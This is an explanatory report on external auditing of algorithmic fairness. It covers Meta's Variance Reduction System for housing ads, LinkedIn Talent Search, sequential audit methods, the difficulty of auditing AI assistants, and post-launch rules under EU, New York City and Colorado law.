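$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{g} \left|\,\text{eligible ratio}_g - \text{delivery ratio}_g\,\right|$$

Suppose 40% of an ad's impressions went to men and 60% to women, while the eligible ratio was 50% each. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. Moving 10% of the impressions from women to men would reduce it to zero. A surplus for any group adds to the variance, so VRS will also cut an ad's delivery to Black users if their share of impressions is above the baseline.

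Whether low variance amounts to demographic parity depends on how one interprets the advertiser's targeting criteria. Meta's own paper on the system, *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), suggests two interpretations. If meeting the criteria makes a user "qualified" for the ad, VRS gives qualified people in every group the same chance of seeing it, which is one of the two conditions of equalized odds. If the criteria are only a rough guess at who might be interested, the result is closer to demographic parity. Under either interpretation, VRS does not correct any bias in the advertiser's choice of audience.

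Meta takes gender from users' profiles and infers race, as one of four categories (Black, Hispanic, White or other), from surname and postcode area. To protect privacy, it collects impressions in batches and adds random noise to each batch's count before adding it to a running total. After $N$ batches, the count has grown about $N$-fold and the typical error from noise only $\sqrt{N}$-fold, so the relative error shrinks as the campaign continues. After 100 batches, however, the error is still ten times what it would be if Meta added noise once to the final total. Meta can't wait for the final total because it corrects delivery while the campaign is running.

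### Adjusting the bid

The correction takes place in the auction that decides which ad a user sees. Each ad's score is

$$\text{total bid} = \text{advertiser's bid} \times \text{VRS multiplier} + \text{quality}$$

Without VRS the multiplier is 1. A hypothetical ad with a bid of 4 and a quality of 2 then has a total of 6 and loses to an ad with a total of 7. A multiplier of 1.5 on the bid raises its total to 8, so it wins, while a multiplier of 0.5 lowers its total to 4.

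The software that chooses the direction receives a numerical summary of the user's activity and whether each group is currently over-served or under-served by that ad, but not the user's gender or race. Meta trains it on simulated auctions. After each batch of impressions, it gains one point for every impression that went to an under-served group and loses one for every impression that went to an over-served group. If women are under-served and a batch of ten impressions includes seven women and three men, the total is 4. The software has to predict that total by assigning a value to each of the ten users from their activity alone. Over many batches, it learns which kinds of activity are associated with which group.

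VRS doesn't use group membership directly but depends on a close substitute for it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) observes that if the system achieves its goal, the effect is the same as using group membership itself. VRS is hard to place in the legal distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact because it has no group label for the individual but is designed to produce a result defined by group.

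One model handles gender and another handles race, and each votes on every ad. VRS raises the bid only if both vote to raise it. Otherwise, the simpler of the two versions that Meta tested leaves the bid unchanged, and the other version lowers it. By the published description, that second version lowers the bid even when the two models' votes are tied.

VRS uses multipliers of fixed size, and it is better at keeping an ad away from a user than at getting it shown. In past auctions, the upward multiplier would have put a housing ad first about 40% of the time, while the downward multiplier would have put it last about 85% of the time.

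### Meta's results and the compliance targets

Meta tested both versions on live traffic for two weeks. The table shows how much each version reduced the share of housing ads whose variance exceeded 10%, compared with ads that had no correction.

| Version | Gender, simulated | Gender, live | Race, simulated | Race, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises bids only | 84% | 54% | 51% | 30% |
| Raises and lowers bids | 92% | 76% | 68% | 54% |

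These are relative reductions. If 40% of ads had exceeded the limit by race before the correction, a 54% reduction would still leave about 18% above it. The live reductions were 14 to 30 percentage points smaller than the simulated ones in every case, which is a good reason to discount corrections tested only in simulations. Timmaraju and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra infrastructure that live service requires and to auction behaviour that the simulator doesn't reproduce. The improvement was steep in the first few days and usually took two weeks to level off.

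The settlement's targets specify what share of housing ads must stay within a given variance. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), the reviewer's fifth report, compares them with Meta's results for May to August 2024:

| Variance limit | Target, 300 or more impressions | Result | Target, over 1,000 impressions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
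| Gender, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, but about one in seven of the larger ads still missed its baseline for race by more than 10%. Some allowance is reasonable for small ads, because an unbiased ad with 300 independent impressions would miss an even split between men and women by more than 5 percentage points about 7% of the time. With 1,000 impressions, that would happen less than 0.2% of the time, so chance explains very little of the shortfall among larger ads.

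Guidehouse recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied for each ad, and got the same figures. To test the calculation, it created artificial users and ads and had Meta process them 30 times, with new privacy noise each time. The noise changed the average share of ads within the limits by less than 0.6 percentage points. But for one ad, the measured variance by race ranged from 3.12% to 14.07%, although the impressions were identical in every run. The noise therefore has little effect on the compliance figures, but it may sometimes cause the correction to adjust a bid in the wrong direction, because the correction works on one ad at a time.

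The measured variance also depends on the rule for assigning race. Meta assigns a race when the estimated probability of that race is at least 50%. When Guidehouse raised the threshold to 60%, the average variance fell, even though delivery hadn't changed. Guidehouse considered 50% reasonable because it is common practice, which is a fair defence of the choice but doesn't show that the labels are correct.

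### An experiment with 36 pairs of ads

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), Imana, Shen and colleagues tested VRS as ordinary advertisers, without access to Meta's data. They ran each ad twice, once with VRS and once without.

To compare delivery with and without VRS, the researchers used two copies of each non-housing ad and declared one as housing. They couldn't use real housing ads because advertisers must declare them as housing, which switches VRS on, and Meta may reject an undeclared one. They chose ads for a hair product stereotypically associated with Black women, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product because they expected the audiences to be skewed without VRS.

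The researchers drew their audiences from North Carolina's voter file, which records gender and race. Each list had 30,000 people, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, White men and White women. Meta tells advertisers the region of the people who saw an ad, but not their race. For the tests of race, the researchers took only Black voters from some regions and only White voters from the others, so that they could infer viewers' race from their region.

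Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and got about 1,500 impressions. Six ads, three audiences and two characteristics made 36 pairs:

| | Without VRS | With VRS |
|---|---|---|
| Variance by race | Above 10% in all 18 pairs | Below 10% in all 18, and below 5% in 15 |
| Variance by gender | Already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs | Lower still in some pairs |

The result for race is strong evidence that VRS does what the settlement required. It held for every ad and every audience, and it was measured using the race listed in voter records instead of the surname-based estimates that VRS uses. These ads had little gender disparity to correct.

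#### Fewer people reached

Across all the pairs, VRS also reduced an ad's reach (the number of different people who saw it) by an average of 9.82% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02%. These are largely the same finding, because reaching 9.82% fewer people on a fixed budget makes each person about 11% more expensive to reach. This affects advertisers first, but it also harms people looking for a home if fewer of them see the ad.

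The average doesn't show who lost out. Suppose an ad reaches 600 people in one group and 400 in another, and after a correction it reaches 380 in each. This is levelling down, which means reducing a disparity by making the better-served group worse off without benefiting the other.

Imana and colleagues examined the six pairs that used the hair-product ad. Both groups lost reach under VRS in all three gender pairs and one of the three race pairs. In another race pair, one group lost a substantial number of people and the other gained far fewer. A monitor that reported only variance would have recorded an improvement in all three race pairs.

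VRS's bid adjustments may contribute to levelling down, since lowering a bid takes effect more reliably than raising one. But six small campaigns for one product can't establish how often levelling down happens in housing ads. The researchers corrected an error in their original figures for men's reach and costs, but their conclusions stayed the same.

#### Employment and credit ads

The researchers then reran the hair-product ad, declaring it as an employment or credit ad. The table gives the share of impressions that went to Black users.

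| How the researchers declared the ad | Black users' share |
|---|---|
| Not declared | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The estimated baseline was 42%, so ads declared as employment or credit stayed more than 10 points away from it. Their results were much closer to the uncorrected result than to the housing result. Meta had said all three categories used the same system, but only housing had binding targets. Meta may apply looser limits to employment and credit ads, or the correction may work less well for them. Either way, an announcement that Meta has extended VRS to a new kind of ad is weak evidence of how much VRS changes the delivery of those ads. This comparison also covers only one product and three audiences.

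#### Limits of the experiment

Only Meta knows the true baseline for each ad. The researchers estimated it by averaging the delivery ratios of all the ads that ran with VRS, which is partly circular. If VRS had missed its target by five points in the same direction every time, the estimate would have shifted too, hiding the error. They could check the estimate independently against the subset of listed voters whom Meta could match to accounts. About 43% of those voters were Black, close to the estimated baseline of 42%, and 45% were men, the same as the estimate. A large error in the baseline is therefore unlikely.

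The use of non-housing ads is a more serious limitation. The researchers picked products likely to attract a skewed audience, so the corrections, and perhaps the costs, may be larger than for a typical housing ad. They also inferred from public statements that declaring an ad as housing switches VRS on. If the declaration changes anything else about delivery, the measured effect of VRS would include that change.

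Two further choices affect the cost figures. The researchers showed the two copies of each ad to different audiences so that the copies wouldn't bid against each other, but the copies then faced different competitors. Each campaign also lasted one day, whereas Meta's results took two weeks to settle. Imana and colleagues saw VRS take effect within a few hours, but the loss of reach over a month-long campaign could be larger or smaller than 10%.

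### What the targets leave out

Some of these problems start with the settlement, which defines success in terms of impressions. Imana and colleagues give the example of a housing ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. If the baseline is an even split, the variance is zero, even though 100 men and only one woman have seen the ad. They recommend measuring reach, the number of different people who see an ad, instead. This would be a simple change for Meta, which already reports reach to advertisers.

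The targets also count every ad equally, regardless of its number of impressions. For race, 19% of ads with over 1,000 impressions may exceed the 10% limit, and the targets don't restrict which ones. To estimate the possible effect, the researchers took about 33,000 political ads from Meta's public library, with 1.3 billion impressions in total. If the exempt 19% were the largest ads, they would account for 79% of impressions, compared with about 19% if they were selected at random. Under the stricter 5% limit, which 39% of ads may exceed, the largest 39% would account for 90% of impressions.

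This calculation shows only what the rules permit, and there is no evidence that Meta exempts large ads deliberately. Political ads may also differ from housing ads in how unevenly their impressions are distributed. But the reviewer could determine whether large ads are being exempted by using data it already has to compare the sizes of ads that meet the limits with those that don't. Imana and colleagues recommend this comparison and separate targets for small and large advertisers.

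The targets also set no minimum for total delivery, so Meta can meet them by showing an ad to fewer people in every group. A rule that VRS must not reduce an ad's impressions below the uncorrected level would prevent the simplest kind of levelling down. A rule about the number of people reached would work better, since impressions can be kept up by showing the ad repeatedly to fewer people. Upturn's *Minimum Standards and an Evaluation of Meta's Variance Reduction System* (2025) presents the researchers' analysis as guidance for lawyers and enforcement agencies that may negotiate the next such agreement.

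### Splitting the budget instead

Imana and colleagues also tested a much simpler correction. They split the $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, White men and White women, and compared the combined result with a single $20 campaign under VRS. They ran this comparison 36 times, with the same six products.

In the large majority of comparisons, splitting the budget reached more people in each measured group (Black, White, male and female users), at a lower cost per person. A more balanced audience therefore doesn't require the loss of reach seen under VRS. Advertisers can also understand a split budget, whereas Meta doesn't disclose how VRS changes a campaign's bids or costs.

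Equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions, because some groups cost more to reach. The researchers present the method as an example of what is possible, not a finished solution. Four groups are easy to manage, but combining two genders with Meta's four racial categories would require eight campaigns, and adding age bands would quickly leave each campaign with too little money to run.

A larger obstacle is that advertisers usually don't know the race of the people they want to reach, and Meta bars them from targeting housing ads by gender. Meta would have to split the budget for them, using the same inferred labels as VRS. It already divides budgets automatically for other purposes, so the engineering should be manageable. But splitting a budget by race explicitly uses group membership, and lawyers would have to consider whether that counts as disparate treatment. VRS raises the same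 question, though its use of group membership is less obvious.

### Whether the system still operates

The settlement's four-year term started when the court approved the agreement on 27 June 2022. When the U.S. Department of Justice announced the targets in January 2023, it said court oversight would end on 27 June 2026. Neither the department nor Meta appears to have announced an extension, so Meta's legal duty under the settlement to run VRS, meet the targets and report on them has almost certainly ended. The government's promise not to sue over the same allegations during the term has almost certainly ended too.

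Public reporting stopped well before that. The U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc*, lists five reports by the reviewer, the last from October 2024 with an update that December. At one report every four months, three more were due by December 2025, but the page listed none of them then. The department had last updated it on 21 January 2025. The reviewer may have kept working without publication, or the reports may have stopped. The parties could end the agreement early with the court's approval, but there is no public sign that they did.

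It is less clear whether VRS still runs. In December 2023, Meta promised to post the reviewer's reports on its announcement page as they came out. By July 2026, the page had no later updates and no notice that Meta had withdrawn the system. According to its developer documentation, *Ads and Commerce*, Meta still required advertisers to declare housing and employment ads in June 2026, and a category for financial products had replaced the one for credit in January 2025. Those declarations also trigger targeting restrictions, so the requirement doesn't prove that VRS still adjusts bids.

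Repeating the paired test would be the most direct way to find out whether Meta has switched off or weakened the correction. The 18 pairs for race cost at most $720 in advertising. If the copies declared as housing ads now had the same skewed audiences as the other copies, that would be strong evidence that Meta has done so.

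## Checking a monitor from outside

An operator's dashboard is weak evidence that its live bias monitor works, because the operator chooses the measure, the groups, the threshold and the traffic. Suppose an assistant serves women and men equally well on other tasks, but its resolution rate for career questions is 10 percentage points lower for women. If career questions make up 5% of each group's traffic, the overall gap is half a point, so a dashboard with a 2-point tolerance shows no problem even though all its numbers are correct. Another team using the same logs could report career questions separately and raise an alarm.

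Internal teams have better data than outsiders. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, note that OpenAI could run its study of users' names only because it had access to sensitive internal data. But they argue that internal evaluation can't replace outside scrutiny, because a company's priorities and incentives limit what its staff look for. Hiring an outsider doesn't solve this if the company keeps control of the data. The reviewer in Meta's settlement, for example, recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied.

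### What to ask for

Anyone judging a claim that a live monitor works should ask the operator for the following:

| Ask for | What the answer should contain |
|---|---|
| Definitions | The formula, the groups, the tolerance, and when the operator chose them |
| Coverage | The share of traffic, languages and countries that the monitor scores, and the share of users with a group label |
| Label errors | How often labels match what users say about themselves, for each group |
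| Detector errors | The shares of biased responses missed and unbiased ones wrongly flagged, measured on the operator's own traffic |
| Alarms | Every alarm in a stated period, how long the gap had existed, and how many alarms were false |
| Actions | What staff changed after each alarm, how long that took, and which alarms they dismissed |
| Results before and after | Each group's results separately, with margins of error, preferably from a live experiment |

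If a monitor has never raised an alarm, the system may be fair, or the monitor's threshold may be too loose. The test with artificial gaps described earlier can show which is the case. Separate results for each group would show any levelling down.

LinkedIn's published 2018 test of re-ranking covers the definitions and part of the results, but it can't establish how the product works today.

### The audit of LinkedIn Talent Search

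*An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* describes a 2025 test of LinkedIn's search tool for recruiters, which researchers from three US universities ran without the company's permission or knowledge. They used Recruiter Lite, which costs $170 a month, because the full product is available only to established companies and costs many thousands of dollars a year. Recruiter Lite shows at most 2,000 different candidates a day and 1,000 per search. It also hides the details of anyone more than three connections away from the account holder.

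The researchers' software ran 78 searches and recorded the rankings of about 26,000 candidates. Forty searches used a job title, such as "civil engineer". The others combined skills and titles from real job postings. The researchers narrowed these searches until the tool could list every match, so that they could calculate what share of the matching candidates were women. The software repeated most searches on five consecutive days. It never opened a profile, because LinkedIn adjusts later rankings to a recruiter's behaviour.

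To label gender, the researchers compared first names with US birth records and used two commercial services for names missing from those records. The labels matched a manual check of 5,700 profiles 95% of the time. Race was much harder to label because the researchers had names but no addresses. With four categories, the software's labels matched those of human annotators on only 65.5% of 400 profiles. Merging the categories into "White" and "other" raised this to 72%, which is still too low for firm conclusions. The audit found racial disparities in individual searches but no consistent pattern.

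#### How far the rankings missed their targets

The audit measured exposure in two ways. The first is the difference between a group's share of all matches and its share of the first results. The second, MinSkew, applies the skew measure from LinkedIn's 2018 test to whichever gender is worse off. A MinSkew of zero means that both genders are on target.

| First results | Average MinSkew | Equivalent share of target for the worse-off gender |
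|---|---|---|
| 25 | −0.360 | 70% |
| 50 | −0.278 | 76% |
| 75 | −0.247 | 78% |
| 100 | −0.213 | 81% |

LinkedIn had reported a MinSkew of −0.011 for the first 100 results after re-ranking, or about 99% of the target. The difference between that and −0.213 is far too large to be due to variation between days or searches. With a target of 40 women in the first 100 places, DetGreedy would deliver 40, whereas a MinSkew of −0.213 corresponds to about 32.

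These figures are good evidence that the lists didn't meet LinkedIn's published standard, but they don't establish bias against women on their own. MinSkew is always the score of the worse-off gender, so chance alone makes it negative. If 40% of a large pool of candidates were women and the tool listed everyone in random order, average MinSkew would be about −0.19 for the first 25 places and −0.09 for the first 100. The targets are also uncertain for the job-title searches, because the researchers couldn't see every match.

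The direction of the gaps is better evidence of a disadvantage for women. In nearly every search where the researchers had the full list, women had less than their share of the first 25 places. Results for the job-title searches were more mixed. Women were under-represented near the top in searches for software developers and civil engineers, while men were under-represented there in searches for human resources managers and interior designers.

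The audit concludes that LinkedIn probably still applies some correction for gender, because the gaps shrink further down the list. The shrinking gaps are weak evidence, since a group's share of the results must approach its share of all matches near the end of the list, however the list is ordered.

#### Who stays in the results

A recruiter may repeat a search over several days, so the researchers also measured churn, the share of a group's members who appear near the top on the first day but not on a later one. In the top 25 and top 50 places, churn was about 7 percentage points higher for women than for men. The researchers couldn't tell whether candidates disappeared because they had found jobs or because the algorithm had moved them. If the algorithm moved them, women had less time to be noticed, which a single day's measurements would not show.

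#### What it means for a company that already re-ranks

The audit can't show why LinkedIn's results differ from its published figures. The company may have changed its method since 2019, and its 2023 framework uses predictive parity, which a ranking can satisfy without representing each gender in proportion. LinkedIn may also label gender differently from the researchers, or set its targets using candidates they couldn't see, since Recruiter Lite showed them only the candidates visible through one account's network.

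A company in this position should measure the first page as recruiters see it, once every later step that can move candidates has run, and should do so over several days. It should also publish which method it currently uses. The researchers ask LinkedIn for that documentation, for search access that doesn't depend on a personal account, and for group totals by state or city. They also want test profiles that real recruiters can't see, because LinkedIn's spam detection and identity checks stopped them from creating fake candidates.

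### How many queries a verdict takes

An auditor who faces a daily cap or pays for each query will want to stop as soon as they have enough evidence. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) presents a test for this situation. The auditor has a set of profiles with known group labels, submits them one at a time in random order, and sees only whether the system approves each one.

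The researchers set a tolerance of 5 percentage points for the gap in approval rates, but this is a policy choice that statistics can't settle. After each decision, the software finds the two approval rates that best explain the results if the gap exceeds the tolerance, and the two that best explain them if it doesn't. It then compares how probable each explanation makes the observed decisions:

$$\Lambda = \log \frac{\text{highest probability of the data with a gap above 5 points}}{\text{highest probability of the data with a gap of 5 points or less}}$$

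The audit finds a violation when the ratio reaches 16 ($\Lambda \approx 2.77$) and compliance when it falls to about 0.21 ($\Lambda \approx -1.56$). If neither happens within 4,000 queries, or before the profiles run out, the result is inconclusive.

If the system steadily approves 30% of group A and 20% of group B, the audit finds a violation after about 820 profiles from each group. If the rates are 26% and 20%, the gap is only one point above the tolerance, and the audit would need nearly 20,000 profiles from each group, about ten times the budget.

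Pitsiorlas and colleagues tested the method on small neural networks that use census data to predict whether someone earns over $50,000. They compared men and women, and ran each audit 20 times. "High earners" in the table are people who actually earn that much, so those rows test one of the two conditions of equalized odds.

| Dataset and rate compared | True gap | Average queries | Correct verdict | Inconclusive |
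|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, everyone | 17.2 points | 191 | 100% | 0% |
| ACS, everyone | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 75% | 25% |
| Adult, high earners | 7.5 points | 2,751 | 20% | 80% |
| ACS, high earners | 2.0 points | 2,711 | 70% | 30% |

A large gap takes a few hundred queries to confirm, while one near the tolerance often can't be settled at all.

An auditor sometimes needs fewer queries when it can see the model's raw scores instead of only its decisions. For the 9.2-point gap, the average number of queries fell from 2,349 to 708, but there was no consistent benefit for high earners. Another limit is that an audit of raw scores measures a gap in scores, which isn't the same as a gap in decisions.

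The stopping points also don't guarantee a fixed error rate. In one setting not shown in the table, 2 of 20 runs found a violation in a compliant model. An auditor who needs a firm limit on false accusations could use the betting test with a tolerance instead. Both methods work for an assistant only when its output can be reduced to a number or a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether it refuses a request.

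### Why an assistant is harder to audit than a recommender

The LinkedIn researchers could see a ranked list and count who was on it. An assistant gives each user a private answer, so an outsider has to create both the users and the questions, and then judge the answers. Most outsiders cannot detect small effects, because doing so takes too many answers. In the earlier example, detecting a net stereotype rate of 0.1% took about 23,500 pairs. An auditor using ordinary accounts would do better to focus on a few tasks where large differences are likely, such as career advice.

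An auditor can't use a new account to test how an assistant treats someone who has used it for months, because the account has no history. This matters because the bias in OpenAI's study was stronger for names stored in memory. The auditor therefore needs pairs of accounts with the same history except for details of identity. Each question can also change what the assistant remembers, so the auditor should restore the original history before asking the next one. Otherwise, a question about childcare might affect the answer to a later question about nursing.

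Raman and colleagues want companies to disclose how much of a user's history they store and how they use it. They propose that companies publish the general method and let each user see the details that apply to them. Without this information, an auditor can't tell which parts of a test account's history matter. Recommenders also personalise, but an auditor can often limit the effect by not clicking on anything, as the LinkedIn researchers did. This isn't possible with an assistant, because an auditor has to give it information to have a conversation.

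A model update during an audit can be mistaken for bias. If an auditor tests women's accounts on Monday and men's on Tuesday, and the company changes the model overnight, any resulting difference will look like a gender gap. The auditor should alternate between the accounts, record the model version and time of every answer, and repeat a fixed set of questions to detect changes. Testing through the programming interface makes this easier, but the consumer product may use different instructions or memory. The auditor should also repeat the audit after major updates.

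### What the law requires after launch

As of December 2026, none of the main laws on monitoring or bias audits in the EU, New York City and Colorado requires real-time bias assessment.

| Law | Main duty | Timing | General assistant | Recommender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Monitor high-risk systems in use | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Only for a high-risk use | Applicant ranking, but not films or shopping |
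| EU Digital Services Act | Assess risks and undergo an independent audit every year | Already applies | Only if part of a designated service, or designated itself | On designated platforms |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Independent bias audit before use, no more than a year old | Enforced since July 2023 | Only if it substantially helps to screen applicants or staff | Only if it does the same |
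| Colorado SB 26-189 | Notices, explanations and records, but no bias audit | From January 2027 | Usually exempt | Product recommendations exempt |

#### The EU AI Act

*Chapter IX* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a plan for post-market monitoring, in which they collect and review experience from a system's use to identify any need for immediate correction. The definition does not specify how quickly providers must take measurements. For stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment, the high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

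The European Union's 2026 amendment also gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans. Providers of stand-alone systems would then have three months to use them before the rules start. Systems on the market before that date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could therefore release a hiring tool in November 2027 and avoid the monitoring duty until it changes the design significantly.

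Under the amendment, the EU's AI Office supervises most assistants whose provider also built the underlying model, and AI within very large platforms. The office can order access to a system and appoint independent auditors. The amendment changes who enforces the Act but doesn't make a general assistant high-risk.

#### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act is the EU law that most directly regulates large recommenders. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess whether their design, including their recommenders, threatens fundamental rights, including protection from discrimination. They must do this at least once a year and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on these risks. An independent auditor checks their compliance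 every year.

The law gives outsiders access to some data, including the moderation records that FairMon used, and lets approved researchers request more. It doesn't prescribe a fairness measure or a maximum gap between groups, so a platform can comply without publishing any comparison between them.

#### New York City's hiring audits

Local Law 144 covers employers and employment agencies that use software to substantially assist or replace human judgment in hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must calculate the rate at which the software selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, then divide each rate by that of the most-selected group. The employer must publish a summary of the audit.

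The city's rules define a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific job. The law therefore doesn't cover searches for people who haven't applied, which are the main use of LinkedIn Talent Search. Raman and colleagues also criticise the law's exemption for tools with human oversight, because studies have found that such oversight often fails to prevent bias.

#### Colorado's new law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

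Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers software that materially influences decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, credit and health care. People who receive an unfavourable decision get an explanation within 30 days, a chance to correct their data, and human review where that is commercially reasonable. Developers must tell the businesses that use their software about significant updates and keep version records for three years. These records would help an auditor match a test to a model version, but the law doesn't give auditors access to them.

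A general chatbot is exempt if nobody intends or markets it for these decisions and its usage policy forbids them. The law also exempts advertising, product recommendations and "search". It clearly covers software that ranks job applicants and affects who is hired, but a recruiter's search for potential candidates might count as exempt "search". Only the attorney general can enforce the law. EPIC objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that many of the businesses likely to use such software are exempt. Existing discrimination law still applies to these decisions.

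### The case for disclosure, and the objections

Raman and colleagues argue that a law can't set one acceptable gap for a general-purpose assistant, because nobody knows in advance what people will use it for. They would instead require companies to gather and share information. Model suppliers would study how training choices affect fairness and disclose which businesses use their models. Companies that run products would disclose what people use them for, which groups their users belong to and how personalisation works. Evaluation would continue after launch, using both real and artificial data, and outsiders with legal protection would do some of it.

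One argument for outside checks is that users rarely notice a disparity. A woman who gets a vaguer answer about her career doesn't see the answer a man received, so a complaints system will miss the difference. Another is that one model may serve hundreds of products. If several employers' hiring tools share a model, it may disadvantage the same applicant at every employer, and nobody can investigate this without knowing which tools use the model.

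The main objection is cost. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports fears that the state's 2024 law would drive technology companies away, and the European Union says the burden is heavier than expected, partly because of delays in the technical standards that companies need in order to comply. Raman and colleagues accept that broad duties could favour large companies, which can more easily afford them. They suggest scaling requirements to the possible harm and the company's resources. That is sensible, but small size alone shouldn't exempt a company, because it can still do serious harm if its software screens job applicants.

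Trade secrecy is a weaker objection to most of the checklist above, because a company can publish its error rates, alarms and results by group without revealing its code or model weights. Raman and colleagues would reserve demographic data for auditors and agencies. They don't ask for training data or fine-tuning methods, partly because companies treat these as proprietary and partly because outsiders don't yet know how to interpret them.

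Colorado lets a business withhold trade secrets from someone who received an unfavourable decision, provided it tells them it has done so. That person cannot check whether the secrecy is justified. The EU handles this better by letting a regulator or its appointed auditor examine a system confidentially. But the AI Office can use that power only to enforce duties in the AI Act, and the Act doesn't require an ordinary assistant's operator to measure whether it serves different groups equally well.
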